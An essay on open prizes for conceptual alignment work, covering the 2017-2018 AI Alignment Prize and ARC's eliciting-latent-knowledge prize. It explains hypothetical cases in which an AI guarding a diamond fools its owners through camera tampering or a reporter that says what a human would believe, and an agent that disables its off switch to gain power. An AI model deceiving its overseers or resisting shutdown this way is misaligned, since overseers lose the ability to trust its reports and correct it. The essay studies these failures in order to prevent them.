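# Open prizes for conceptual alignment ideas and what outside entrants contributed

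## What an open prize asks for and what it could show about outsiders

Since 2017 several organizers have offered prize money to anyone who could make progress on a core problem of AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The main cases are the AI Alignment Prize (2017–2018), a prize that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered in 2022 for work on "eliciting latent knowledge", and the AI Alignment Awards (2022–2023). The Awards covered two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, how to design a useful agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. The organizers wanted written ideas, such as a definition, a proof or a proposal for training a system differently. Because anyone could enter, the contests are also relevant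 to a dispute about whether people outside the field have ideas that it lacks.

### Problems that nothing yet scores

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want, but adds that this leaves open which humans, in which domains, and what "want" means (*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of an October 2025 talk). Developers now align their models largely by training them on people's ratings of their outputs, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) acknowledges that humans will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so current techniques will not scale.

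Much alignment research is ordinary experimental work, but some is conceptual. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. Experiments and formal methods aren't enough to check conceptual research, so people have to think the matter through, as in philosophy, where Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress.

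Here, a problem counts as conceptual if its solution would be an idea, definition, proof or training strategy that no experiment or benchmark yet scores. This is slightly wider than Carlsmith's category, which leaves out mathematics as normal science. I include proofs because a correct proof rarely settles an alignment question by itself. Somebody still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions describe any AI system that people might build, which a proof checker cannot do.

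ARC's problem is a good example. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, operating locks and traps too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners watch through a camera and want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They can train it by rewarding answers they judge correct. But if a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, the owners judge wrongly, and an AI that tells the truth gets less reward than one that says what a person watching the screen would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would favour the truthful AI. Testing a method does not show whether it works, because the owners cannot tell an honest answer from a successful deception.

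The work is quite different where a benchmark exists. In 2026, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents had devised ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception, and that their best method outperformed the ideas of experienced researchers. Anthropic could make that comparison because it had a scale, the share of the gap between baseline and perfect performance that each method closed, whereas nobody has such a scale for the diamond in the vault.

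### Paying afterwards, and paying anyone

An open prize offers money to anyone, whatever their credentials, for entries that judges assess after they are written. The organizer does not have to predict who will do good work, as a funder paying a grant or salary does, which helps when nobody knows what a promising candidate looks like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, draws the same distinction in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He does not expect great alignment work from simply paying celebrated scientists in other fields $5 million each. He sees more hope, though "not significant hope", in separating advance payments to people who might do good work later from a credible promise of large sums to anyone who has already done it.

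The entrant bears the risk instead. In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, looked into a very large alignment prize and noted that a salary secures close to full-time work, while a prize may secure ten hours of optional attention. The study took a self-described junior generalist about sixteen hours, but the point is hard to dispute. Some organizers have tried to find new thinkers by paying people while they work. Refine, an incubator that the AI company Conjecture ran in 2022, paid five people a stipend, covered their travel and housing, and gave them ten weeks of repeated feedback on their ideas. Conjecture planned no further cohorts. Its *What I Learned Running Refine* gives as one reason that fully pursuing the programme's aim would have taken more effort.

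In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the proposals, held that only astronomy could supply one, but the practical solution was a clock made by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, use the story as evidence for what outsiders can do. They also draw attention to the wording of the Act, which specified in degrees how accurate a method had to be. A clock could therefore qualify despite Newton's view. They regard a clear statement of the problem and a criterion for its solution as indispensable to any scheme of this kind.

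Conceptual problems have no such criterion. Rethink Priorities considered this a main obstacle to a large alignment prize. It relayed a warning from Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, that entrants need to know what a winning proposal requires, and that "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work" is a poor substitute. Rethink Priorities advised keeping to challenges closer to engineering. The organizers of the conceptual contests mostly had to rely on researchers' opinions.

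### Who is missing from the field

Irving thinks the people missing from alignment research are in other disciplines. Irving estimates that all alignment research to date amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single conceptual step has sometimes turned a hopeless problem into an easy one, and public-key cryptography rests on a small number of such ideas. If few people have looked at alignment, and from few angles, a complexity theorist or an economist may be more likely to see something new there than in a mature field. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, went further in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Shimi argued that newcomers who learn from established researchers adopt their view of the problem, and that it is a mistake to believe a conceptual researcher needs a background in machine learning.

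OpenAI took nearly the opposite position when it announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. It called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and appealed to machine-learning experts to switch fields. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the reasoning at more length in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). Nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often from crude tricks and intuition, with little help from sophisticated theory. Aschenbrenner expects the same of alignment and thinks abstract work on decision theory, cut off from real systems, will not solve it. Aschenbrenner does think conceptual work can help identify methods that might still work on superhuman systems, provided that somebody then tests them on present models. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, conceded in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with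 Jan Leike* (2023), that alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and that experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

Both camps want to recruit people who do not yet work on alignment. Aschenbrenner counted perhaps 300 alignment researchers, compared with 100,000 or more in machine learning. The camps disagree about where the recruits should come from, and therefore about what an open call for ideas should bring in.

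If Irving is right, a wide call should turn up at least a few ideas that are new to the organizers, and some of the best should come from people trained in other subjects. A low average standard would not count against his view, since one good reframing could make up for hundreds of failures. One disappointing contest would not count against it either, because Irving also holds that experts need well-posed problems written in the language of their own discipline, and a contest might fail just because it didn't provide them. If OpenAI is right, the entries worth having should come from people who train models for a living. Other people's proposals should tend to fail because they conflict with some fact about how neural networks learn, and a contest for written ideas would be an odd way to look for a training method.

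On a gloomier forecast, the entrants' discipline hardly matters. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) guessed that about three quarters of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers need around five years to reach something plausibly useful. Wentworth described these as personal impressions. Yudkowsky doubts that even accomplished scientists would do much better, because success in a field where results are quickly shown to be right or wrong is weak evidence of how someone will manage without that feedback. If Wentworth and Yudkowsky are right, an open call should yield many entries but few distinct ideas, and the prizes should go to people who already knew the literature.

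The best data on how outsiders perform come from industrial science. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could try to solve them for a cash award. The companies' own laboratories had already failed to solve most of these problems. Outside solvers solved 49 of the 166. Among the 320 solvers with usable survey answers, those who placed the problem further from their own expertise were somewhat more likely to win, with each step on a seven-point scale raising the odds by 3.3 percent. In one case, a protein crystallographer used methods common in crystallography to explain a pathology that had baffled toxicologists.

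The effect is modest, rests on 39 winners, and concerns a particular sort of outsider. About 65 percent of the solvers held doctorates, and all of them had read the problem and decided that their knowledge applied to it. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against extending the result to people from vastly different fields, who may never have entered. The companies also knew what a solution would look like before they posted the problem. So the study makes Irving's hope reasonable, but it doesn't show that the effect carries over to problems where nobody can write down the criterion for a solution.

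### Three kinds of outsider

"Outsider" can mean someone outside the organizing body, outside alignment research, or outside machine learning. Almost every entrant is outside the organizing body, so a win by someone who is an outsider only in that sense shows little more than that the organizer had not thought of everything. A mathematician who has read alignment forums for years is also outside machine learning, but not outside alignment research. An engineer who trains large models but has never read about alignment is an outsider to alignment research, and is the kind of person OpenAI hoped to recruit.

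Conceptual alignment work can be about ordinary machine-learning systems. A reply under Conjecture's announcement of Refine pointed out that Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, does mostly conceptual work on such systems. Refine's intake also shows how seldom a complete stranger to the field turns up. The programme looked for unusual perspectives, but of the five people it chose, two had deep ties to the field, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was relatively new to it.

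### What to look for in a contest

Four facts about each contest are relevant to the dispute: how many entries it received, what backgrounds the entrants and winners had, how novel their proposals were, and what the organizers concluded.

The number of entries mainly measures how many people a prize reached. Solved problems on InnoCentive had drawn 16.8 submissions on average, compared with 7.0 for unsolved ones, but that may only mean that easier problems attract more people. The entrants' backgrounds matter more than the number of entries. Marie Buhl, then at Rethink Priorities, observed that a prize won't achieve much unless a large share of its contestants are new to alignment, since otherwise it just moves existing researchers from one problem to another. Buhl also suspected that the people most motivated by money might not be the best researchers.

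An idea's novelty can be judged by three tests. It may be new to the judges. It may be new to the alignment literature, even if economists or logicians have had it for decades. Or later researchers may build on it. An idea can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Of InnoCentive's winners, 72.5 percent said they had based their submissions wholly or partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. The companies were glad to pay because the solutions were new to them. An alignment prize can likewise reward an idea that a blog post set out years earlier, if the judges missed it. Later use takes the longest to appear and depends least on what the judges have read, though researchers can overlook a good idea for reasons unrelated to its merit.

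The organizers' verdict on an entry also depends partly on who judges it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, in 2,130 pairings, and found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. In a field experiment on a NASA robotics contest, *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs. Evaluators with expertise in several domains rated the designs as more novel than single-domain specialists did, but rated their feasibility about the same. A panel of only alignment researchers might therefore undervalue the entries Irving hopes for. Such errors can last when no experiment corrects them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, note that nineteenth-century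 physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether without good evidence, until experiment and Einstein's theory forced them to drop it. They count many alignment research tasks among those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

A contest is an imperfect test of what outsiders can contribute. It has no control group, so nobody knows what the field would have produced in the same months with the same money. Entrants select themselves, so the results miss people such as an economist with a good idea who never heard of the prize or had no free weekend. The judges also decide what counts as good, and capable judges disagree. For example, Wentworth's leading example of a newcomer's bad idea was to train an AI to help align AI. Ten months later, OpenAI announced the goal of building an automated alignment researcher and set aside a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then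 for this effort, called Superalignment.

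## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 and 2018

The first of these contests was small and informal, with no organization backing it. In November 2017, *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev was a longtime contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the writing on alignment appears. Paul Christiano, who had not yet founded ARC, funded the prize and had the final say on the winners.

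### The rules and the four rounds

The organizers did not set a problem. An entry had to be the entrant's own work, contain new ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than humans, and be newly published online. It could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. The organizers excluded general AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems. They said they would judge subjectively, and offered comments on early entries so entrants could improve them before the deadline. They also told readers that the field was open to amateurs and that much of the easy work remained undone.

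Blog posts were eligible for the prize, but not everyone realized it. After the first round, one LessWrong reader wrote that they hadn't thought of a blog post as a legitimate entry and might otherwise have submitted something.

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Awards | Minimum promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 to December 31, 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January 15 to April 1, 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
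| 3 | April 15 to June 30, 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July 15 to December 31, 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The payments total $60,000. LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives a total of $50,000, which is an addition error, since the amounts it lists for the four rounds match the organizers' announcements and add up to $60,000.

The organizers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), reported in *Announcement* that the number and quality of first-round entries far exceeded their expectations, and they tripled the prize money. The rate of entries then fell from nearly five a week in the first round to about one every seventeen days in the last. This drop was steeper than the drop in total entries because the last round stayed open for more than five months.

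Part of the fall may come from a change in how entries were counted. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported entries from 12 participants in the third round, but their earlier totals counted entries, and some people had submitted several. For the fourth round, they asked each participant to submit only one entry. The drop from 37 entries to 12 participants is therefore somewhat less steep than it looks, though the decline is clear.

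### Who won

Seventeen awards went to fourteen people.

| Winner | Position at the time | Winning work, with the round |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Research fellow at MIRI | *Goodhart Taxonomy* (1); several forum posts (2); *Embedded Agency*, with Abram Demski (4) |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate at MIRI | Posts on delegative reinforcement learning (1); *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2); the learning-theoretic research agenda (3) |
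| Alexander Turner | Graduate student; former intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI by the end of round 4 | Posts on whitelisting and on "clinginess" (3); *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* (4) |
| Tobias Baumann | Foundational Research Institute | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (1) |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Foundational Research Institute | A post and paper on the decision theories that different environments would produce (1) |
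| John Maxwell | Unaffiliated | *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration* (1) |
| Alex Mennen | Unaffiliated | Posts on legibility to other agents and on learning the goals of simple agents (1) |
| Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | Australian National University; Everitt also at DeepMind | *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* (2) |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; also a MIRI associate | *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* and other posts (2) |
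| Alex Zhu | Unaffiliated | Posts framing several alignment problems (2) |
| Abram Demski | MIRI | *Embedded Agency*, with Garrabrant (4) |
| Ryan Carey | The announcement gives none | *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* (4) |
| Wei Dai | The announcement gives none | *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (4) |

Garrabrant and Kosoy each won three times and Turner twice, so together they won or shared nearly half of the awards. The winners of the second round alone included a MIRI research fellow and two MIRI associates. The three winners the organizers listed as unaffiliated received a total of $5,000, a twelfth of the prize money.

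Unaffiliated entrants were not necessarily new to alignment. Mennen told a reader that the idea for one post came from AI Summer Fellows 2017, a training programme for people interested in alignment research. Wei Dai belonged to no alignment organization but had been writing about decision theory on LessWrong for about a decade. Turner came closest to being a newcomer. The list included no one who was completely new to alignment and brought an idea from another discipline, and no engineer who had just switched from training large models.

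Less is known about the people who entered and lost, since the organizers published no figures on entrants' backgrounds. When one reader asked for links to all the first-round entries, someone who was evidently an organizer replied that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. Entrants posted some of their submissions in the comments, including an essay on self-deception, a book chapter on military AI, and a proposal to tax the use of robots as heavily as human labour. But nobody has published a review of the losing entries, so it is unknown whether the judges passed over a good idea from an outsider.

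### What the winners proposed

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The winning entry in the first round, Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguishes four ways this can happen but does not try to solve the problem.

In the regressional case, a measure is partly noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. In the causal case, the measure and the goal are correlated, but one doesn't cause the other. Children in homes full of books may read better, but delivering books to a home may change nothing. In the extremal case, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down far outside it, as with a medicine that helps at normal doses and poisons at large ones. In the adversarial case, someone who knows about the measure manipulates it. An AI system that optimizes a stand-in for what people want could go wrong in any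 of these ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Mowshowitz and colleagues acknowledged that Goodhart's law was widely known and rewarded Garrabrant's new way of breaking it down. The entry proved useful in later work. Within months, Garrabrant and David Manheim had turned the taxonomy into a paper, and Manheim was working on a sequel about the adversarial case.

Turner won both his awards for work on side effects. If a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room but forgets to mention a vase in the way, the robot has no reason to go around it. Designers can't list everything a robot must not break, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on having too much impact. Turner's first proposal, whitelisting, gave the agent a list of permitted kinds of change and penalized all others, such as turning a vase into shards.

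Whitelisting has a flaw that alignment researchers call clinginess. If it penalizes the agent for every unlisted change in the world, the agent has a reason to stop people from making such changes. Demski, later a winner himself, commented that this seemed the most damning failure of the approach. Turner wrote the second of the two winning posts in response.

Attainable utility preservation, which won in the fourth round, drops the list. The designer gives the agent its main goal along with a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with what people value. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after the action, and how well it could pursue the same goal if it did nothing at that moment. It pays a penalty for the difference. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

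R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the reward for the main task, Qᵢ is how much of auxiliary goal *i* the agent could achieve from then on, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The absolute value bars around the difference matter most, because with them the rule penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Smashing the vase lowers the agent's ability to reach any goal that involves the vase. Disabling its own off switch raises its ability to reach almost every goal, since an agent that nobody can switch off has longer to pursue them. The rule penalizes both actions, although the designer mentioned neither vases nor switches. So a rule meant to prevent breakages also discourages an agent from gathering power.

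The designer still has to choose λ. If it is too low, the agent can cause damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. The method also depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, which is hard to define when the agent is already in the middle of a task.

The idea was new but similar to existing work. Earlier in 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had proposed penalizing an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner's version instead penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals, counting increases as well as decreases. Turner later tested it in larger simulated environments and proved theorems about when agents tend to seek power, so the idea also meets the criterion of later use, at least by its inventor.

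Kosoy's work is the most mathematical of the three. Learning theory studies what a learner can guarantee before it knows what world it is in. A standard measure is regret, the gap between what the agent achieves and what it would have achieved by following the best policy for its actual environment:

regret = (expected value of the best policy) − (expected value of the agent's policy)

A regret bound is a proof that an agent does nearly as well as the best policy for its environment, whichever environment in some broad class it faces. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to state alignment problems in these terms, so that "the agent learns what its user wants and acts on it safely" becomes a theorem with explicit assumptions.

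Traps, Kosoy's term for mistakes that the agent can never undo, are a problem for the usual theorems. Most learning algorithms find out that an action is bad by trying it, which is no use if the action is fatal. Kosoy's first-round entry, on delegative reinforcement learning, addressed this by letting the agent hand a decision to a human adviser, whom the theory assumes to avoid traps and to have some chance of picking a good action. The agent watches, learns which actions are safe, and acts alone only where it has enough evidence. Under those assumptions, Kosoy proved a regret bound despite the traps. Whether real human advisers meet the assumptions is an empirical question.

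The agenda that the AI Alignment Prize helped to produce outlasted the prize and became the subject of another one. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* announced $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023, with a possible research job for the winner.

These entries are respectable contributions, and several are still in use. They also came from people who already knew the field's debates. Turner's penalty addressed an established problem, and Garrabrant and Kosoy did this kind of research at MIRI.

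### Did the prize cause any of the work?

A dispute about what the prize should reward began in April 2018, when Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the second-round results gave first prize to Everitt and Hutter. A reader objected that their 67-page paper was already in the works and had merely come out at the right time. The reader could not see the point of paying for it if the prize was meant to stimulate research that would not otherwise exist.

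Christiano evidently wrote the reply, since its author described the prize money as his own. He wanted people doing good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he thought withholding it from work that would have happened anyway would not help. He also thought such a rule would force every winner to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, because nobody can easily check what would have happened without it. Others agreed that it was better to reward good output regardless of what caused it. The objector conceded that a formal rule would be unwise but still thought this case was clear-cut.

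The argument returned under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last *Announcement*, in January 2019, which closed the prize. One commenter, who worked on LessWrong, observed that none of the winners seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment. They either worked on it full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. This commenter had not entered because producing anything likely to win seemed to require about a month of work. (The comment counts 16 awards; the announcements list 17.)

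Turner replied that this was wrong in at least one case. At the time of the third round, Turner was researching computational molecule design and finishing coursework, and had developed whitelisting in spare time, working perhaps five to ten hours a week for a few months. The core idea came within the first hour of thinking about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out side effects as a research problem. The post on clinginess took about thirteen hours, including five on presentation.

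So someone with another main occupation could win without a month of free time. But Turner's reply does not show that the prize caused the work. Turner had developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and then extended it as a final project for a statistics course. By January 2019 Turner had also been an intern at CHAI, according to *Former CHAI Intern Wins AI Alignment Prize* (CHAI, 2019). The prize's judges and an established research centre therefore found the same promising newcomer at about the same time.

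Another commenter thought the prize had failed for this reason. In their view, it had come to offer money for the best alignment work of the past few months, most of which the winners would have done anyway, so it gave other people little reason to start. Two more readers shared the impression that it wasn't worth entering against such winners, although one of them had never felt like part of the intended audience.

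Two repeat winners gave the best evidence on the other side. Garrabrant said that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in a drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and would probably not have been finished without the prize. Finishing it also got Garrabrant into the habit of writing publicly, which led to later posts. Kosoy said that without the prize her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda would probably not exist, or would have come much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt that an essay suited this contest.

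These are the winners' own recollections, and nobody can check them, but they are specific, and neither winner had to say such things to get paid. In both cases, the prize led someone already in the field to write down ideas they already had. That is useful, particularly when ideas circulate in conversation and private notes, but it is different from finding new thinkers.

In the one account of the prize drawing an amateur in, a LessWrong reader wrote in early 2018 that it had prompted them to put real effort into alignment. They were confident that the money was not the reason. They guessed that they had taken the contest as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs, and it helped that they had once argued with one of the winners as an equal. There is no record of whether this reader ever produced anything, and the later entry figures suggest that few others stayed.

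### Why it ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev officially explained that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but participation had slowed from round to round and they did not think it worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev added in the comments that he had suggested cancelling it. He thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty, and after that he had no good ideas for making the contest grow. He did not enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause.

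He also argued that the contest depended on prestige, since nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Fewer entries meant less prestige, which would lead to even fewer entries. A commenter doubted this, pointing out that four rounds were not much data and that a smaller field gives each entrant a better chance of winning, so the number of entries ought to level off somewhere above zero. The chances did improve, from about one entry in seven winning an award in the first two rounds to four in ten in the last. But entrants could not know the odds in advance, and anyone judging by the list of past winners would have guessed that they were poor.

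Discouragement may explain part of the decline. One entrant suggested that about thirty people had entered early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they thought they could produce. The entrant had felt the same way in the second round. If this is right, choosing the best work drove away the people the organizers had hoped to attract.

Slepnev considered offering ten times as much money but expected that to attract mostly bad entries. One of the organizers argued that people rarely work for the mere chance of money unless the sum is absurdly large, and that the real remedy was prestige, which is hard to come by. A commenter replied that nobody had yet tried hard enough with money, and that a productive researcher might make a living from prizes if together they paid enough, regularly enough. Another commenter thought that organizers should commit,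 when announcing a prize, to keep awarding it for a substantial time, since a change in incentives might take more than a year to work. On this view, established researchers would naturally win at first, and capable newcomers would spend months preparing only once they trusted that the rewards would still be there.

We can't tell from the four rounds whether prestige or cash attracted entrants, because the prize money never varied much. The winners' comments suggest prestige. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money, and credited Maxwell with having said the same after the first round. But people who enter a contest with a small prize are presumably satisfied by one, and a contest worth millions might draw others. In 2022, Christiano's organization, ARC, ran a larger trial with its prize for eliciting latent knowledge.

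LessWrong lists two bottlenecks for the prize, the lack of prestige and the organizers' time. Reading about a hundred entries on any aspect of alignment, and commenting on many of them, is a lot of work for three people. One participant in the discussion still thought the prize was a good way to spend money, but said its main drawback was the time it took. Someone asked whose time that was and got no clear answer.

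By the end of the discussion, accounts from Turner and others had persuaded a commenter, apparently Slepnev, that the money would do more good if it brought more people into the field. He now thought a competition was probably the wrong way to do this, because beginners needed gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes chance. He suggested something closer to a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

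Several people discussed mentoring. One suggested a smaller prize for anyone who substantially helped a new researcher with an entry. Another objected that senior researchers were the scarcest resource in the field and that most of those able to mentor were already doing it, so paying them more would only take time away from research. The commenter suggested instead that mentors take on teams, that beginners help one another, and that people in other fields teach general research skills. The commenter also thought that AI safety camps, where participants work on research projects together, had been significantly more effective than the prize.

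One design would have split the prize in two. The first part would be a conventional award, meant to raise the field's prestige. The second would run continuously and pay for any work above a certain standard, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it. This would have directed money to people without funding, which the actual contest did only occasionally.

Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize and invited people to pester him if he had not done so within a month. People did so several times, and a later reader who looked through his posts could not find the write-up. The last of the six posts that LessWrong lists under the prize is the announcement that closed it, so the write-up seems never to have appeared.

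## The eliciting latent knowledge prize: the problem, the rules and the entrants

Christiano's next prize set a single problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows when people cannot check its answers. ARC considered this problem, ELK for short, central to alignment, and in January 2022 it offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for proposed solutions. (ARC has no connection with the ARC Prize for the ARC-AGI reasoning tests.)

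### What the predictor knows

ARC's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The AI's central part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show next. The owners rate some of these forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast would get a good rating.

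The AI searches for videos that the owners will like, and they will like a video of a diamond on its pedestal whether or not the diamond is there. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling for general readers, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI might also find such a trick by itself, since a search through enough plans will include some that tamper with the camera.

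If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the thief has left with it, it must be using information about the photograph somewhere in its calculations. ARC calls this information latent knowledge because the model uses it but does not output it. If the owners could extract it, they could check whether the video shows what is really in the room and reject any plan for which it doesn't, even if they didn't understand how the trick worked.

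The owners could also install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it might stop working against a sufficiently capable AI. They also think the situation is already dangerous if people need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. People could refuse to build such systems, but if plans that nobody understands turn out to work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to use them.

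### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that learns to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The owners can't supply correct answers for cases they don't understand, so they train the reporter on easy ones. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that they can follow its actions and easily spot any attempt at tampering. They reward the reporter when its answers match their own, and hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

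To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owners both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of linked quantities in which learning the value of one changes the probabilities of others. The owners' net might have one quantity for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a separate quantity for what is at each point in space.

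Suppose the owners ask whether the diamond is in the vault. A reporter could get from the predictor's net to an answer in two ways. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's entries and converts it into the owners' terms. The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

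| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| The robber takes it after covering the lens clumsily | It is gone | No | No |
| The robber takes it after tampering that nobody can detect | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

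The first three cases can go into the training data, but the fourth can't be included with the right label because nobody can tell that the diamond has gone. In the training data, the owners' beliefs match the facts, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Training adjusts a model to improve its score, so it could produce either reporter.

The owners have this problem even if they never make a mistake. Any mistake they do make favours the human simulator, which copies it. If training produces the human simulator, the reporter won't expose a plan that fools them. The plan gets a good rating for its video, and the reporter tells the owners that the diamond is safe.

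### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers look for better methods by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world where the method might fail, specifying how the predictor works and how people label the data. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is implausible or contradicts itself. If that fails, the builder has to find a new method. The argument about the two reporters was one round of this game.

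In another round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 checks for those and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows that the diamond is gone and labels it as gone, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer.

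The breaker answers with a better human simulator, which checks the video for all hundred weaknesses, as an extremely thorough person might. This simulator matches every label the operator can supply, but it still gives the wrong answer if the AI exploits something no human knows about, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

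The builder can then propose AI assistants that help people understand more of the world, including transistors. The breaker replies that training a model to explain how a protein folds, in terms people can follow, may take much more computation than training one only to predict the result. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might also take far more resources than training the predictor did. ARC wanted a method that added only a little to the resources needed for training, because otherwise a developer who skipped it would have an advantage.

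To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases do not count. The breaker doesn't have to show that the world in question is likely, and Christiano and colleagues concede that no real AI will reason purely with a Bayes net. They insist on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to find another. They also think it speeds up their research, because they can reject an idea by working through a simplified example instead of running an experiment.

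The game came closer to giving entrants a criterion than conceptual problems usually do. Entrants could read the known counterexamples and check a proposal against them before sending it in. But someone at ARC, usually Mark Xu, still had to decide whether a counterexample worked and whether it was new, and ARC warned that the game's rules were not fully precise. Xu later cautioned Rethink Priorities about contests whose only criterion is the opinion of a few researchers.

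### What ARC would pay for

Entrants could win a prize without solving ELK. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the counterexamples described so far, even if a new one could defeat it. To earn $50,000, a proposal had to be new to ARC and either seem promising enough or require a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, proposals that came with new counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem or were interesting in some other way.

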